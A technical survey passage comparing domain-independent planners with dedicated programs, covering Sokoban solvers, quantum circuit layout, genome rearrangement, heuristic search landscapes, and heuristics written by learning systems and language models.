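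Researchers usually test Sokoban programs on XSokoban, a set of 90 levels, with ten minutes allowed for each. *The FESS Algorithm*, by Shoham and Schaeffer, reviews two decades of attempts. Rolling Stone, an early program that combined a distance estimate with many refinements, solved 59 levels. Talking Stones solved 54 by working out the order in which to put the boxes away, and a program that divided the maze into rooms and tunnels solved 10. Later, Sokolution solved 81, and Takaken reportedly solved 86.

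Shoham and Schaeffer's own program, published in 2020, solved all 90 in a total of 229 seconds. FESS stands for Feature Space Search. It describes each state with four numbers, called features:

- **Packing:** how many boxes are on their targets, in an order the program works out beforehand by playing the level backward.
- **Connectivity:** how many separate regions the boxes divide the maze into.
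- **Room connectivity:** how many links between rooms the boxes obstruct.
- **Out of plan:** how many boxes are in areas that the packing will soon cut off.

States with the same four values belong to the same cell. The program visits the occupied cells in turn. In each cell, it makes the untried move with the lowest accumulated weight from any state there and adds the resulting state to the search. A push that opens a path but brings no box closer to a target improves connectivity without improving packing. The new state may be the only one in its cell, so the program soon returns to it. LAMA alternates between open lists for a similar reason, but it computes both of its heuristics from the task description, while people designed these features for Sokoban.

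The program also treats an entire journey of one box as a single move. The first level takes 97 pushes and 250 steps by the player, but only nine of these longer moves. However, each state now has far more possible moves, because a box might go to almost any empty square. Seven hand-written procedures, called advisors, therefore each recommend at most one move per state. One looks for a box to put on a target, for example, and others look for boxes that are in the way. Recommended moves have a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1, so the program tries sequences of recommended moves first. It rules out a move only if it has proved that the move leads to a dead end, so bad recommendations can slow the search but can't make it miss a solution.

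This guidance takes time to compute, and the program expanded only about 340 states per second. But it needed only 77,600 states for the whole set. The first level took 12, while level 29, where the features guided the search poorly, took a third of the total. The solutions contained roughly 18% more pushes than the best known ones.

Shoham and Schaeffer also tested the program with less knowledge of Sokoban. With only the packing feature, it solved 70 levels, 20 fewer than with all its features. When they also replaced its search method with weighted A*, it solved 65. Even this weakest version used a packing order designed for Sokoban, so it was not close to a domain-independent planner.

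These results compare only Sokoban programs. The International Planning Competition has also used Sokoban, but with different levels, so a planner's coverage there is weak evidence of how many of the 90 levels it would solve. There is good reason to expect a large gap between general planners and these programs. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in the same year as FESS, describes Sokoban as one of the hardest domains for planners of the time.

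Results on the XSokoban set probably overstate how well dedicated programs solve Sokoban in general. According to Sokoban Solver Statistics' *XSokoban*, the targets in all 90 levels are clustered in a corner or a single room, and programs often use algorithms tailored to this arrangement. Levels with scattered targets might be harder for them. Comparisons with older programs also involve different computers, and Rolling Stone's score is uncertain, since the same page lists 57 solved levels instead of 59.

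Four published programs can now solve the whole set of Sokoban levels. One of them, Curry, has no hand-made features, packing order or procedure for detecting dead ends. Its time limit was 24 hours, 144 times the ten minutes allowed for the others. This ratio is only a rough indication of how much time Sokoban knowledge saves, because the programs may not have needed all the time they were allowed. But Curry's success shows that a program can solve these levels without such knowledge if it has enough time.

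Some methods in dedicated programs are less specialized than they look. Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), who wrote the Sokoban solver Rolling Stone, argue that most of its search techniques apply to any domain with a suitable structure. Researchers have already applied some techniques developed for Sokoban to sliding-tile puzzles. A general planner could adopt such techniques, but it would need a way to recognize the domains they suit.

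### A planner for quantum circuits

A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on quantum bits (qubits). Circuit designers usually assume that a gate can act on any two qubits, but on many real machines only neighbouring qubits can interact. Layout synthesis assigns each qubit in the circuit to a physical one and inserts SWAP gates, which exchange the contents of two neighbouring qubits. Each added gate increases the risk of error, so the aim is to use as few SWAP gates as possible.

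One small circuit that adds numbers has two-qubit gates between qubits 0 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 0. It fits directly onto a machine with four qubits connected in a square. The circuit needs one SWAP gate on IBM's five-qubit Tenerife machine, which has no such square, and none on the 14-qubit Melbourne machine.

Shaik and van de Pol (2023), in *Optimal Layout Synthesis for Quantum Circuits as Classical Planning (full version)*, translated layout synthesis into PDDL. One action applies a gate from the circuit if its two qubits are neighbours and all the gates it depends on have been applied. Another inserts a SWAP gate. Every plan must apply all the original gates, so the shortest plan uses the fewest SWAP gates, and any optimal planner can find it.

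One study compared the planners with two specialized tools that look for optimal layouts, OLSQ and QMAP, and with SABRE, a fast program that does not guarantee an optimal layout. On Tenerife, all the programs solved all six test circuits. The planners took about as long as QMAP, usually four or five seconds, while OLSQ took between 7 and 136 seconds. The second test used 13 circuits on Melbourne, with limits of three hours and 48 GB of memory.

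| Program | Circuits solved (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Fast Downward, first encoding | 6 |
| Fast Downward, intermediate encoding | 8 |
| Fast Downward, final encoding | 11 |
| OLSQ | 3 |
| QMAP, restricted to selected parts of the machine | 2 |
| QMAP, whole machine | 0 |
| SABRE, not necessarily optimal | 13 |

The planner solved all three nine-qubit circuits, whereas OLSQ solved none with more than five qubits. On a tiny circuit with six gates, OLSQ took 517 seconds and the planner took about four. Shaik and van de Pol suspect that QMAP did badly because the number of variables in its formulas grows exponentially with the number of qubits.

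One difference in the rules might have favoured the planner. QMAP has a faster mode that doesn't use spare physical qubits, although using them sometimes saves a SWAP gate. Shaik and van de Pol therefore repeated the test with spare qubits forbidden for both programs. The planner still solved eleven circuits and QMAP solved seven, one of them with an extra SWAP gate, so the planner's lead was smaller but clear.

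Although OLSQ and QMAP are specialized tools, they translate the layout problem into logical constraints and pass these to a general-purpose constraint solver. The experiment therefore mostly compares two kinds of general solver, each with a translation that people wrote for quantum circuits. Planning is not clearly the best of these approaches. *Optimal Layout-Aware CNOT Circuit Synthesis with Qubit Permutation* (2024), which deals with a related problem, recommends SAT solvers, which search for a way to make a logical formula true, as a promising way to prove that a solution is optimal.

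The planner's success also depended on how Shaik and van de Pol wrote the domain. Their first encoding used separate actions to place each qubit and to move from one layer of the circuit to the next. The intermediate version dropped the layers. In the final version, the first gate that uses a qubit also places it, so the planner never considers positions where that gate would be impossible. On one circuit with 16 two-qubit gates, these changes cut the running time from 1,825 seconds to 58 and then to 7.

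None of this counts as advice in the competition's sense, because the domain file contains only actions, preconditions and effects. But people who understood both quantum circuits and planners made the changes, and their translator program generates a new set of actions for every circuit. Even with only the first encoding, the planner would have beaten the specialized tools, by 6 circuits to 3.

SABRE, a dedicated program that does not prove its layouts optimal, found a layout for every circuit, taking about two minutes for a hundred attempts at each. Five of its 13 layouts used more SWAP gates than necessary. On one five-qubit circuit it inserted 13 SWAP gates, while a planner took 86 seconds to find a layout with 10 and prove that no better one exists. On the two largest circuits the planner ran out of time, and SABRE's layouts were the only ones available. A general planner is therefore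 the better choice here for circuits of moderate size when minimizing SWAP gates is very important, and SABRE is better for large circuits.

### Planning the evolution of genomes

Biologists can estimate how closely two species are related by counting the events needed to turn one genome's gene order into the other's. This is a natural planning problem. A state is an arrangement of genes, an action is an event such as reversing a stretch of the genome, and a least-cost plan gives the distance between the two species.

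Erdem and Tillier used TLPlan in *Genome Rearrangement and Planning* to study the mitochondrial genomes of animals and the chloroplast genomes of plants in the bellflower family. They added constraints to control the search, which made the planner hand-tailored rather than domain-independent. Uras and Erdem later extended the approach in *Genome Rearrangement and Planning: Revisited* to genomes with several copies of a gene or different sets of genes. *Computing Genome Edit Distances using Domain-Independent Planning* (2011) applied planners to the same kind of problem without search advice.

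Erdem and Tillier saw flexibility as the advantage of planning over existing methods. A user can limit the number of events or make the cost of an event depend on the length of the stretch of genes it affects. A new cost rule may invalidate the algorithm that makes a dedicated program fast. A planner that supports action costs needs only a new description, although it may then take longer to find a plan.

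## Why the gap is small in some domains and exponential in others

In Blocks World, short dedicated programs ran orders of magnitude faster than general planners, while in quantum circuit layout a general planner beat the specialized tools. Much of this variation comes from how well the delete relaxation suits a domain. The rest depends on whether the plan has to be optimal, how hard the domain is for any program, and how people write the domain file.

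### Local minima, benches and dead ends

FF searches for states with lower and lower values of h, so its speed depends on how far away the next lower value is. In *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, Hoffmann (2005) studied this distance in 30 benchmark domains. He used h+, the length of the shortest relaxed plan, because he could prove theorems about it that would be hard to prove about FF's approximation.

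His analysis uses a few terms from the study of local search:

- **Plateau:** a set of states with the same h, connected by paths along which h doesn't change.
- **Local minimum:** a plateau outside the goal from which every path to a lower h first passes through a higher one.
- **Bench:** a plateau where a single step lowers h from some of the states but not from all of them.
- **Exit distance:** the number of steps from a state to the nearest state that has the same h and a successor with a lower one.

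Suppose a domain has no dead ends and its exit distances never exceed a constant *c*, however large the task. Each of FF's breadth-first searches then goes at most *c* + 1 steps deep. If at most *b* actions are applicable in any state, a search examines on the order of *b*^(*c*+1) states, which is polynomial in the size of the task because *c* is fixed. h+ starts at no more than the number of actions, and every search lowers it by at least 1, so the whole run also examines a polynomial number of states. If exit distances grow with the task, a single breadth-first search can take exponential time.

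The truck problem shows how a bench can grow. With nine more places on the road between A and B, the truck needs ten drives to reach the package, and h+ starts at 13. As in the original problem, driving to the package doesn't lower h+, which stays at 13 until the truck loads the package. With one truck on one road, a breadth-first search gets through this bench quickly. With many trucks on a branching map, the number of states it examines can grow exponentially with the distance.

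As an example of a local minimum, suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and D is next to them on the table. The goal is the same tower on top of D. A real plan has to take the tower apart and rebuild it. In the relaxed task, A stays on B even after the hand has lifted it, so a relaxed plan doesn't include the rebuilding. The values of h+ along the shortest plan depend on whether the domain includes a robot hand.

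| Version of Blocks World | h+ after each step |
|---|---|
| With a hand, which picks up and puts down in separate steps | 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Without a hand, where one action moves a block | 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

With the hand, h+ has to rise before it can fall below 4, so the start is a local minimum. Reaching a lower value takes seven steps, or 28 if the tower has ten blocks. Without the hand, h+ never rises, so the same puzzle has only a bench.

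Hoffmann also sorted the domains by their dead ends. In some domains, the planner can undo every action. Others have irreversible actions but no dead ends. In some domains with dead ends, h+ is infinite at every dead end because even the relaxed task has no plan. In others, h+ is finite at some dead ends, so the heuristic doesn't detect them. The table places eight of his domains, counting the two versions of Blocks World separately.

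| Domain | Dead ends | Reaching a lower h+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper, Logistics | none | takes at most two steps |
| Tower of Hanoi, Blocks World without a hand | none | no local minima, but no limit on the length of benches |
| Blocks World with a hand, DriverLog | none | local minima, with no limit on exit distance |
| Rovers | h+ is infinite in all of them | local minima, with no limit on exit distance |
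| Mystery | h+ is finite in some of them | may be impossible, because the search can enter a dead end without warning |

In the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, h+ stays at 10 for the first 511 moves of the shortest plan and drops only when the largest disk reaches its peg. In Mystery, vehicles use up limited fuel, but fuel never runs out in the relaxed task, so h+ can be finite even when every vehicle is stranded.

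Twelve of the 30 domains belong to classes in which FF's search would take only polynomially many steps if it had the exact h+. Computing h+ is NP-hard, so FF uses an approximation. This approximation is infinite in exactly the same states as h+, and Hoffmann's experiments suggest that in many domains it also shares most of h+'s other good properties.

Long and Fox used the 2002 competition as an independent check, testing whether a domain's classical tasks were significantly easier or harder for each of six automatic planners than the competition's classical tasks overall.

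| Domain | Exit distances under h+ | Planners that found it easy | Planners that found it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | bounded | 4 | 0 |
| ZenoTravel (passengers and planes) | bounded | 3 | 0 |
| Rovers | unbounded | 2 | 1 |
| Depots (trucks and stacks of crates) | unbounded | 1 | 3 |
| DriverLog (trucks that need drivers) | unbounded | 0 | 1 |

The results broadly fit the theory, but some planners did well in Rovers and Depots despite those domains' poor landscapes. An unbounded exit distance means that bad tasks exist, but a competition may not include many of them. Long and Fox concluded that their tasks had tended to be easy, which they had not intended.

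Depots is also an example of where advice can help most. It was hard for three of the six automatic planners, but two of the three hand-tailored planners solved it easily compared with their other classical tasks. Stacking crates is much like stacking blocks, so a rule about good towers can guide a planner past the local minima. Rovers doesn't fit this explanation, however, because its smaller tasks were hard for two of the three hand-tailored planners.

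### Why optimal planning can need exponential search

Gripper has one of the best landscapes for FF, but it is hard for planners that must find a shortest plan. Helmert and Röger (2008), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, note that FF and similar planners solve all 20 standard Gripper tasks in a few milliseconds. Two of the best optimal planners of the time solved at most eight, and breadth-first search with no heuristic also solved those eight quickly. Helmert and Röger asked how much a better heuristic could help.

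Let h\*(s) be the true cost of reaching the goal from a state s, and let C be the cost of the shortest plan for the whole task. Suppose a heuristic is too low by a small constant *c*, so that h(s) = h\*(s) − *c*, or 0 where that would be negative. Before A* can return a plan of cost C, it has to expand every state with g(s) + h(s) < C, since any of them might lead to a cheaper plan. For states where h is above zero, this condition becomes

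g(s) + h\*(s) < C + *c*

The left side is the length of the shortest plan through s. For a state on a shortest plan it equals C, so even with *c* = 1, A* must expand every state before the goal on every shortest plan. With a larger *c*, it must also expand states on slightly longer plans. Such a heuristic keeps A* away from long detours but doesn't help it choose between equally good plans.

Gripper has an enormous number of equally good plans, because the robot can carry the balls in any order. With *n* balls, the number of reachable states is

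2 × (2^*n* + 2*n* × 2^(*n*−1) + *n*(*n* − 1) × 2^(*n*−2))

The factor of 2 is for the robot's two possible locations, and the three terms cover states in which it holds no balls, one or two. For four balls, this gives 2 × (16 + 64 + 48) = 256 states. If balls in the grippers count towards the robot's room, then for even *n*, half of all states have an even number of balls in each room, and nearly all of those lie on some shortest plan.

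| Balls | Steps in shortest plan | States A* must expand if h is 1 too low | If h is 3 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 | 246 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 | 11,758 |
| 12 | 35 | 188,413 | 376,806 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 | 10,092,510 |

The largest standard task has 42 balls, for which the formula gives about two quadrillion states even with an error of 1. A dedicated program carries the balls across two at a time until it has moved them all. This produces the shortest plan, 125 steps, without any search.

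The programmer knows that the balls are interchangeable, so only the number in each place matters. If the program also ignores which gripper holds which ball, just 252 distinct states remain for 42 balls. Helmert and Röger write that a general planner that detects this symmetry can also solve Gripper tasks of any size in low-order polynomial time. The exponential gap comes from A* treating equivalent states as different, which a general planner doesn't have to do.

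Equally good plans can also arise without symmetry. In one family of Blocks World tasks, the planner has to move the top block of a tower to the bottom and leave the others in their original order. While the tower is in pieces, the removed blocks can stand separately or in various temporary towers without lengthening the plan. With 15 blocks, the shortest plan has 56 steps, but A* expands 103,071,652 states even when the heuristic's error is only 1. Helmert and Röger constructed this family to show the effect, which can be much milder in ordinary competition tasks. One Blocks World task with a 30-step plan required only 411 expansions at the same error.

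Ruml (2024) presents this result in *Suboptimal Heuristic Search* under the heading "Optimal Search is Provably Impractical". The heading is broader than the theorem, which covers A* and related algorithms that rely only on expanding states and on an admissible heuristic. The theorem doesn't cover symmetry reduction or planners that translate the task into a logical formula. It also doesn't apply to a perfect heuristic, since *c* is then 0. A paper in the *HDIP proceedings* (2011) describes a version of merge-and-shrink that computes perfect heuristics in polynomial time in several benchmark domains.

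### When the domain itself is hard

Helmert and Röger write that many benchmark domains are provably easy to solve if any plan will do but hard to solve optimally, citing results that Helmert published in 2003. Blocks World is one example.

Better heuristics can't remove this difficulty. Helmert and Röger note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time heuristic can stay within a constant of the true cost in any domain from the first four competitions where optimal planning is NP-hard. This applies both to heuristics that a planner derives from the task and to those that an expert writes.

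In some domains, finding *any* plan is hard. Suppose each place in the truck domain has fuel for only one departure, and the truck starts with a package for every other place. It can deliver them all only if some route visits every place exactly once. Deciding whether a map has such a route is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-complete. Mystery, a domain from the 1998 competition, also limits the fuel at each location.

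A specialized program can't avoid the worst case in such a domain, but it may still do far better on the tasks people set. Sokoban on arbitrary boards is PSPACE-complete, as Joseph Culberson proved in 1997, yet Shoham and Schaeffer's program solved all 90 standard levels in under four minutes. Hardness can also narrow the gap, because a specialized program has to search too. This may be one reason the planner was competitive in quantum circuit layout, where the tools that looked for optimal layouts also used search.

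### Working out the same structure for every task

A programmer who writes a delivery program works out the structure of the domain once, while a planner normally starts from scratch on each task, even in a domain it has handled many times.

Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* uses a small example to illustrate the work involved. A highway joins two cities, three cars stay within their cities, one truck drives the highway, and one of two parcels has to go to the other city. A person sees immediately that this parcel must travel by car, then truck, then car again, and leaves the exact routes for later. The planner receives 35 separate facts, such as "parcel 1 is at C", which could combine in 34 billion ways.

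Fast Downward first groups facts that exclude one another. A car can be in only one place, so a single variable for its location can replace several yes-or-no facts. This reduces the 35 facts to six variables with 11,616 possible combinations. The planner then draws a causal graph, which records which variables depend on which others. In the new description, parcels depend on vehicles and vehicles depend on nothing else, so the planner can treat each vehicle's route as a smaller problem. With the original facts, the dependencies in the graph are so interconnected that this structure is hidden.

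Repeating this kind of analysis adds time to every task, but it doesn't by itself produce an exponential gap. The slowdown is much larger when the planner fails to find something useful, such as the symmetry of the balls in Gripper.

Some properties would be worth proving once for a whole domain. Hoffmann proved by hand that Gripper has no local minima under h+, regardless of the number of balls. His first program for finding such proofs took exponential time and succeeded only in two extremely simple domains. In a sequel, *Where Ignoring Delete Lists Works, Part II*, he reports that an analysis based on causal graphs can find such proofs automatically.

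### Listing actions and ordering the domain file

Planners that fill in every action with particular objects also spend time and memory on versions they never use. An action with *k* parameters, each of which can be any of *n* objects, has *n*^*k* versions. Loading involves a truck, a package and a place, so doubling the number of each gives eight times as many load actions. This growth is polynomial within a fixed domain, but it can exhaust a planner's memory before the search begins.

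In the 1998 competition, no planner solved a task with more than about 25,000 ground actions, and results became unreliable above 10,000. By 2002, according to Long and Fox, the largest Depots task had 332,064 ground actions, of which at most 22,924 could be useful in a plan. The number of actions was still a poor guide to difficulty. Rovers tasks had at most 7,364, far fewer than in ZenoTravel, which was generally easier for the planners.

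Even the order of the lines in a domain file affects some planners, although order has no meaning in PDDL and reordering the lines leaves the problem unchanged. Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020), in *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, randomly reordered the facts, actions, preconditions and effects in 13 domains, making 50 versions of each. They ran 12 planners on 20 tasks per domain, with five minutes per task. For five of the planners, the table adds up the worst, median and best results from each domain.

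| Planner | Worst orders | Median | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedalion | 144 | 144 | 145 |
| Arvandherd | 121 | 133 | 151 |
| Mercury | 103 | 104 | 107 |
| Jasper | 96 | 101 | 133 |
| Probe | 67 | 83 | 104 |

In CityCar, one of the 13 domains, Probe solved from 4 to 15 of the 20 tasks. Vallati and colleagues suspect tie-breaking is the main reason for this variation. When several states have the same estimate, many planners take the first or the last one, and the order of the file determines which state that is. Cedalion and Mercury build on Fast Downward, which sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts, and this may explain why their results hardly changed.

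These ranges overstate the effect a user should expect, because Vallati and colleagues picked the best and worst orders for each domain after seeing the results. For Jasper, the median is much closer to the worst result than to the best. But the order can still change a competition ranking. Probe came eighth by median score on a measure that rewards speed, and could have come second or eleventh with different orders.

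Choosing a good order can make a planner up to 25 times faster. The best order for a planner on some tasks in a domain was usually the best on the others too, so someone would need to find it only once per domain. Vallati and colleagues used a machine-learning program to search for good orders by running the planner on training tasks.

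## Heuristics written by learning systems and language models

A heuristic made for one domain can be reused for every later task in that domain, and programs can now write such heuristics. Researchers can therefore measure more cleanly how much efficiency a planner loses by being general. They keep the planner's search, replace only its heuristic, and count how many more tasks it solves. The planning competitions of 2000 and 2002 did not allow this comparison because the planners differed in more than the domain-specific guidance they received.

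### Generating a planner from rules

*Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications* (Srivastava and Kambhampati, 1998) describes CLAY, an early attempt to separate these factors. CLAY combined a general theory of planning with rules about one domain and turned both into program code. People wrote the rules and guided the process, so only part of the programming was automatic.

One rule for Blocks World forbade moving the same block twice in a row. With this rule, the generated planner could turn a tower of 14 blocks upside down in under a minute, and a tower of 22 in under half an hour. Without it, the planner could not turn over a tower of even five blocks.

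Srivastava and Kambhampati also gave the generated planner and a conventional planner, UCP, the same rule that every block must move via the table. The generated planner was faster on both sets of tasks they tried, and on one set UCP was slower with the rule than without it. They suspect that UCP lost time by calling a separate procedure to check the rule at every step, while the generated planner had the check built into its code. Domain knowledge can therefore slow a planner down if applying it to each state takes too long.

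### Learning a heuristic from solved tasks

Newer systems learn from examples instead of rules. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* describes a 2024 method by Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux as the strongest for learning a heuristic for one domain. The method uses the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, a procedure for telling graphs apart.

The training data are states from small solved tasks, each labelled with its true distance from the goal. The method turns each state into a graph with one node for every object and one for every fact that is true or belongs to the goal. Edges connect each fact to the objects it involves. The colour of a fact's node shows the kind of fact and whether it is an achieved goal, an unachieved goal, or a true fact that is not a goal.

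The algorithm then recolours all the nodes in rounds, basing each node's new colour on its old colour and those of its neighbours. At the start of the truck problem, the package is connected to a true fact, "package at B", and an open goal, "package at C". After one round, its colour therefore means "on the ground in the wrong place". A package in the truck gets a different colour, and a delivered package gets a third. The method describes the whole state by how many nodes have each colour.

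Finally, a statistical procedure fits weights so that the weighted sum of these counts approximates the known distances. In the truck domain, a weight of 2 for each package on the ground in the wrong place and 1 for each package in the truck would give the number of remaining loading and unloading steps. The method could learn these weights from tasks with two or three packages and apply them to tasks with twenty. When all twenty start at B and must go to C, the weights account for 40 of the 44 steps. During the search, the planner only has to colour each new state, count the colours and add up the weights.

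Information travels one line further through the graph in each round, so a few rounds cannot capture the length of a long route. This may be why the learned heuristic solved only 28 of 90 tasks in Transport, a delivery domain with a road network, while the FF heuristic solved 41.

### Asking a language model for a heuristic

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, who ran that comparison, replaced the statistical training with a prompt to a language model. The prompt contains the PDDL domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, hand-written heuristics for Gripper and Logistics as examples, parts of the planner's code, and a checklist of common mistakes. The model returns a Python function that estimates the distance to the goal.

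They sent the language model the same request 25 times for each domain, because its answers vary. They tried each heuristic on 99 training tasks, with five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most, using speed to break ties. After that, the planner ran without the language model. It could not return an invalid plan, because the heuristic only affects the order in which the search examines states.

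The final test had 90 new tasks from each of eight domains, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Many were far larger than the training tasks. The largest Blocks World task had 488 blocks, up from 29 in training, and the largest Sokoban task had 79 boxes, up from 4. The new heuristics ran in Pyperplan, an unoptimised teaching planner written in Python. For comparison, the researchers ran the FF heuristic in both Pyperplan and Fast Downward, which is written in C++, a much faster language. They also ran h-add and the Weisfeiler-Leman heuristic in Fast Downward. Every heuristic guided the same plain greedy search. The last column shows the heuristics written by DeepSeek R1, a language model that generates a long chain of reasoning before its final answer.

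| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF, Python | FF, C++ | h-add, C++ | Weisfeiler-Leman, C++ | DeepSeek R1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 24 | 27 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 17 | 25 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Floortile (robots painting floor tiles) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Miconic (elevators) | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 28 | 34 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
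| Sokoban | 31 | 36 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 41 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total (720) | 243 | 295 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

In the same Python program, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 130 more tasks than the FF heuristic. Running the FF heuristic in C++ instead added only 52 tasks to its total. Even in the slower Python program, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 49 more tasks than h-add, the best general heuristic in the test, solved in C++. The experiment did not include the complete LAMA planner. The landmark count by itself solved 295 tasks in C++, the same number as the FF heuristic.

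The results depended heavily on the language model. Heuristics from three other full-sized models solved between 283 and 305 tasks in Python. Heuristics from a much smaller model, trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, solved 214, fewer than the FF heuristic.

For every block that the goal puts somewhere else, the Blocks World heuristic adds 2 for the block itself and 2 for each block above it. It adds 1 if the hand is holding a block that the goal places on another block or on the table. In the five-block example that illustrated TLPlan's rule, B is in place on C, but D and A still have to move. D adds 2, and A adds 4 because E is on top of it. The estimate is 6, which is the length of the shortest plan. The FF heuristic gives 5 because the relaxed plan doesn't have to put E down.

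The new heuristic still makes mistakes that TLPlan's rule would prevent. Once the hand is holding E, putting E on the table and putting it on B both get an estimate of 4. Putting E on B blocks a good tower, but the heuristic doesn't raise its estimate to account for that.

### Better guidance or faster guidance

A heuristic can solve more tasks because it leads the search more directly to the goal or because it takes less time to compute. Coverage doesn't distinguish between these causes, so Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp also counted the states each search expanded, a number that doesn't depend on the program's speed.

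Search with DeepSeek R1's heuristics expanded fewer states than search with the FF heuristic in Blocks World, Spanner, Transport and most Childsnack tasks, so they gave better guidance there. Search with the FF heuristic expanded fewer in Floortile, Rovers and Sokoban. In Rovers, DeepSeek R1's heuristic still solved 32 tasks in Python, compared with 28 for the FF heuristic, presumably because DeepSeek R1's was quicker to compute. With the faster C++ program, the FF heuristic solved 34.

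Most of the advantage over h-add comes from the Spanner domain. A worker walks along a one-way corridor, picks up spanners and tightens nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once, and the worker cannot go back for more. In the relaxed task, a used spanner remains usable, so a relaxed plan needs only one spanner for all the nuts. Each of the six general heuristics tried in C++ solved 30 of the 90 tasks. DeepSeek R1's heuristic assigns a different spanner to each nut and adds a million to the estimate for any nut left without one, which steers the search away from dead ends.

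In the other seven domains together, DeepSeek R1's heuristics solved 303 tasks. Using the best of the six general heuristics in each domain would have solved 315. This comparison favours the general heuristics, because the best one is selected after the results are known and because they ran in C++. But it suggests that much of the benefit of specialization can come from choosing the right existing heuristic for a domain, which is the aim of a portfolio.

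Results from numeric planning support the same conclusion. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025) tested heuristics written by several language models on 360 competition tasks. With the first heuristics from GPT-4.1 that compiled, the planner solved 207 tasks, slightly fewer than the 217 it solved with the best single general heuristic. Trying more heuristics raised the total to 247. A portfolio of six general heuristics solved 295, although those six had performed best on the same tasks. Tuisov and colleagues also had to translate every domain into the programming language Rust by hand.

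### Improving the general heuristic itself

A learning system can also look for a better heuristic that still applies to every domain. Gomoluch, Alrajeh and colleagues (2017), in *Towards learning domain-independent planning heuristics*, trained small neural networks and simpler statistical models on 3,956 states from three domains. When the inputs were basic quantities, such as the number of open goals, the learned heuristics essentially reproduced the goal count. In Transport, counting the open goals directly solved slightly more tasks than the learned heuristics did because it was faster. The models did much better when their inputs included the FF heuristic's value.

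Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used language models to rewrite a heuristic's code over 320 rounds per run. In each round, a model receives an existing heuristic, along with the best ones so far, and writes a changed version of it in C++. If the new version doesn't work, a model gets up to four attempts to repair it. The system then scores it on 100 training tasks from ten domains. It sorts the heuristics by speed and by how well they guide the search, and keeps the best one in each category, so a fast but crude heuristic does not compete directly with a slow but accurate one.

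Nine of the 18 main runs started with the FF heuristic, and the other nine started with a blind heuristic, which only distinguishes goal states from other states. Three of the runs that started with the blind heuristic ended with a higher training score than any run that started with FF.

The heuristic that did best on new tasks also came from a blind start. It solved 368 of 720 tasks from eight domains not covered in training. The strongest existing heuristic, h-add, solved 352, and the FF heuristic solved 350. The new heuristic is a variant of FF, which Gestrin and Seipp take as a sign that the language models had memorised the FF algorithm. It adds a penalty when several actions in the relaxed plan change the same thing, such as the truck's location, and another for each open goal. At the start of the truck problem, these penalties raise the estimate from 4 to 12, twice the true cost.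 The overestimate does no harm in itself, because greedy search uses the estimates only to rank states.

In another run, faster code that computed the same FF heuristic values raised coverage only from 350 to 352 tasks, so most of the winner's gain probably came from better guidance. But Gestrin and Seipp chose the winner by its performance on the test tasks, so its lead of 16 is probably somewhat too high. The heuristic with the highest training score solved only 306 tasks.

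These totals cannot be compared with those for DeepSeek R1's heuristics because two of the eight domains are different. But relative to the FF heuristic in the same program, heuristics written for each domain increased coverage by 53%, while the best evolved general heuristic increased it by 5%.

### Choosing patterns for optimal planning

The heuristics described so far may overestimate the distance to the goal, so none of them can guarantee a shortest plan. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a program that only chooses the patterns for pattern databases. This avoids the problem because pattern databases never overestimate, whichever facts the patterns keep.

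Their planner combines the tables by cost partitioning, which divides the cost of each action among them so that the sum of their values cannot overestimate the true cost. In the truck problem with twenty packages at B, the highest value from any of the twenty single-package tables was 6. With cost partitioning, the first table could keep the full cost of driving and of handling its own package, while each of the other tables counts only the loading and unloading of its own package. The first table then gives 6 and the other nineteen give 2 each, for a total of 44, which is the length of the shortest plan.

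For each of seven domains, the system evolved a pattern-choosing program over 100 rounds, using 129 training tasks. Phung and colleagues compared it with general methods that systematically list small patterns. As a control, they replaced all the facts in the evolved patterns, except the goal facts, with random ones.

| Way of choosing patterns | Tasks solved (of 210) | Without Miconic (of 180) |
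|---|---|---|
| All useful patterns of up to three facts | 75 | 55 |
| Small patterns, filtered by usefulness | 74 | 55 |
| Evolved for each domain | 61 | 57 |
| Evolved, then randomised | 41 | 38 |

The control shows that the evolved programs had found relevant facts. They matched or beat the best general method in five of the seven domains. In Miconic, however, the specialized program solved only 4 of 30 tasks, while the two general methods solved 20 and 19. Patterns of three facts capture the main interactions between passengers and floors in that domain, and the larger evolved patterns covered them less completely.

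Specialization mainly saved computing time here. The planner expanded fewer states with the evolved patterns than with the full set of small patterns on only 15 of 55 tasks, but it was faster overall on 54 of 76. On the 40 tasks that all the compared methods solved, the evolved programs used 1,230 patterns in total and the full set used 49,157, so the planner had far fewer tables to consult at each state.

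### Asking a language model for the plan

A language model can also read the PDDL files and write the whole plan itself, without a search program. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three models on 360 tasks from the same eight domains they had used for heuristics. They created the tasks themselves so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For comparison, LAMA had 30 minutes and one processor core per task, and stopped at its first plan. The researchers then replaced every name in the files with a random string and repeated the test.

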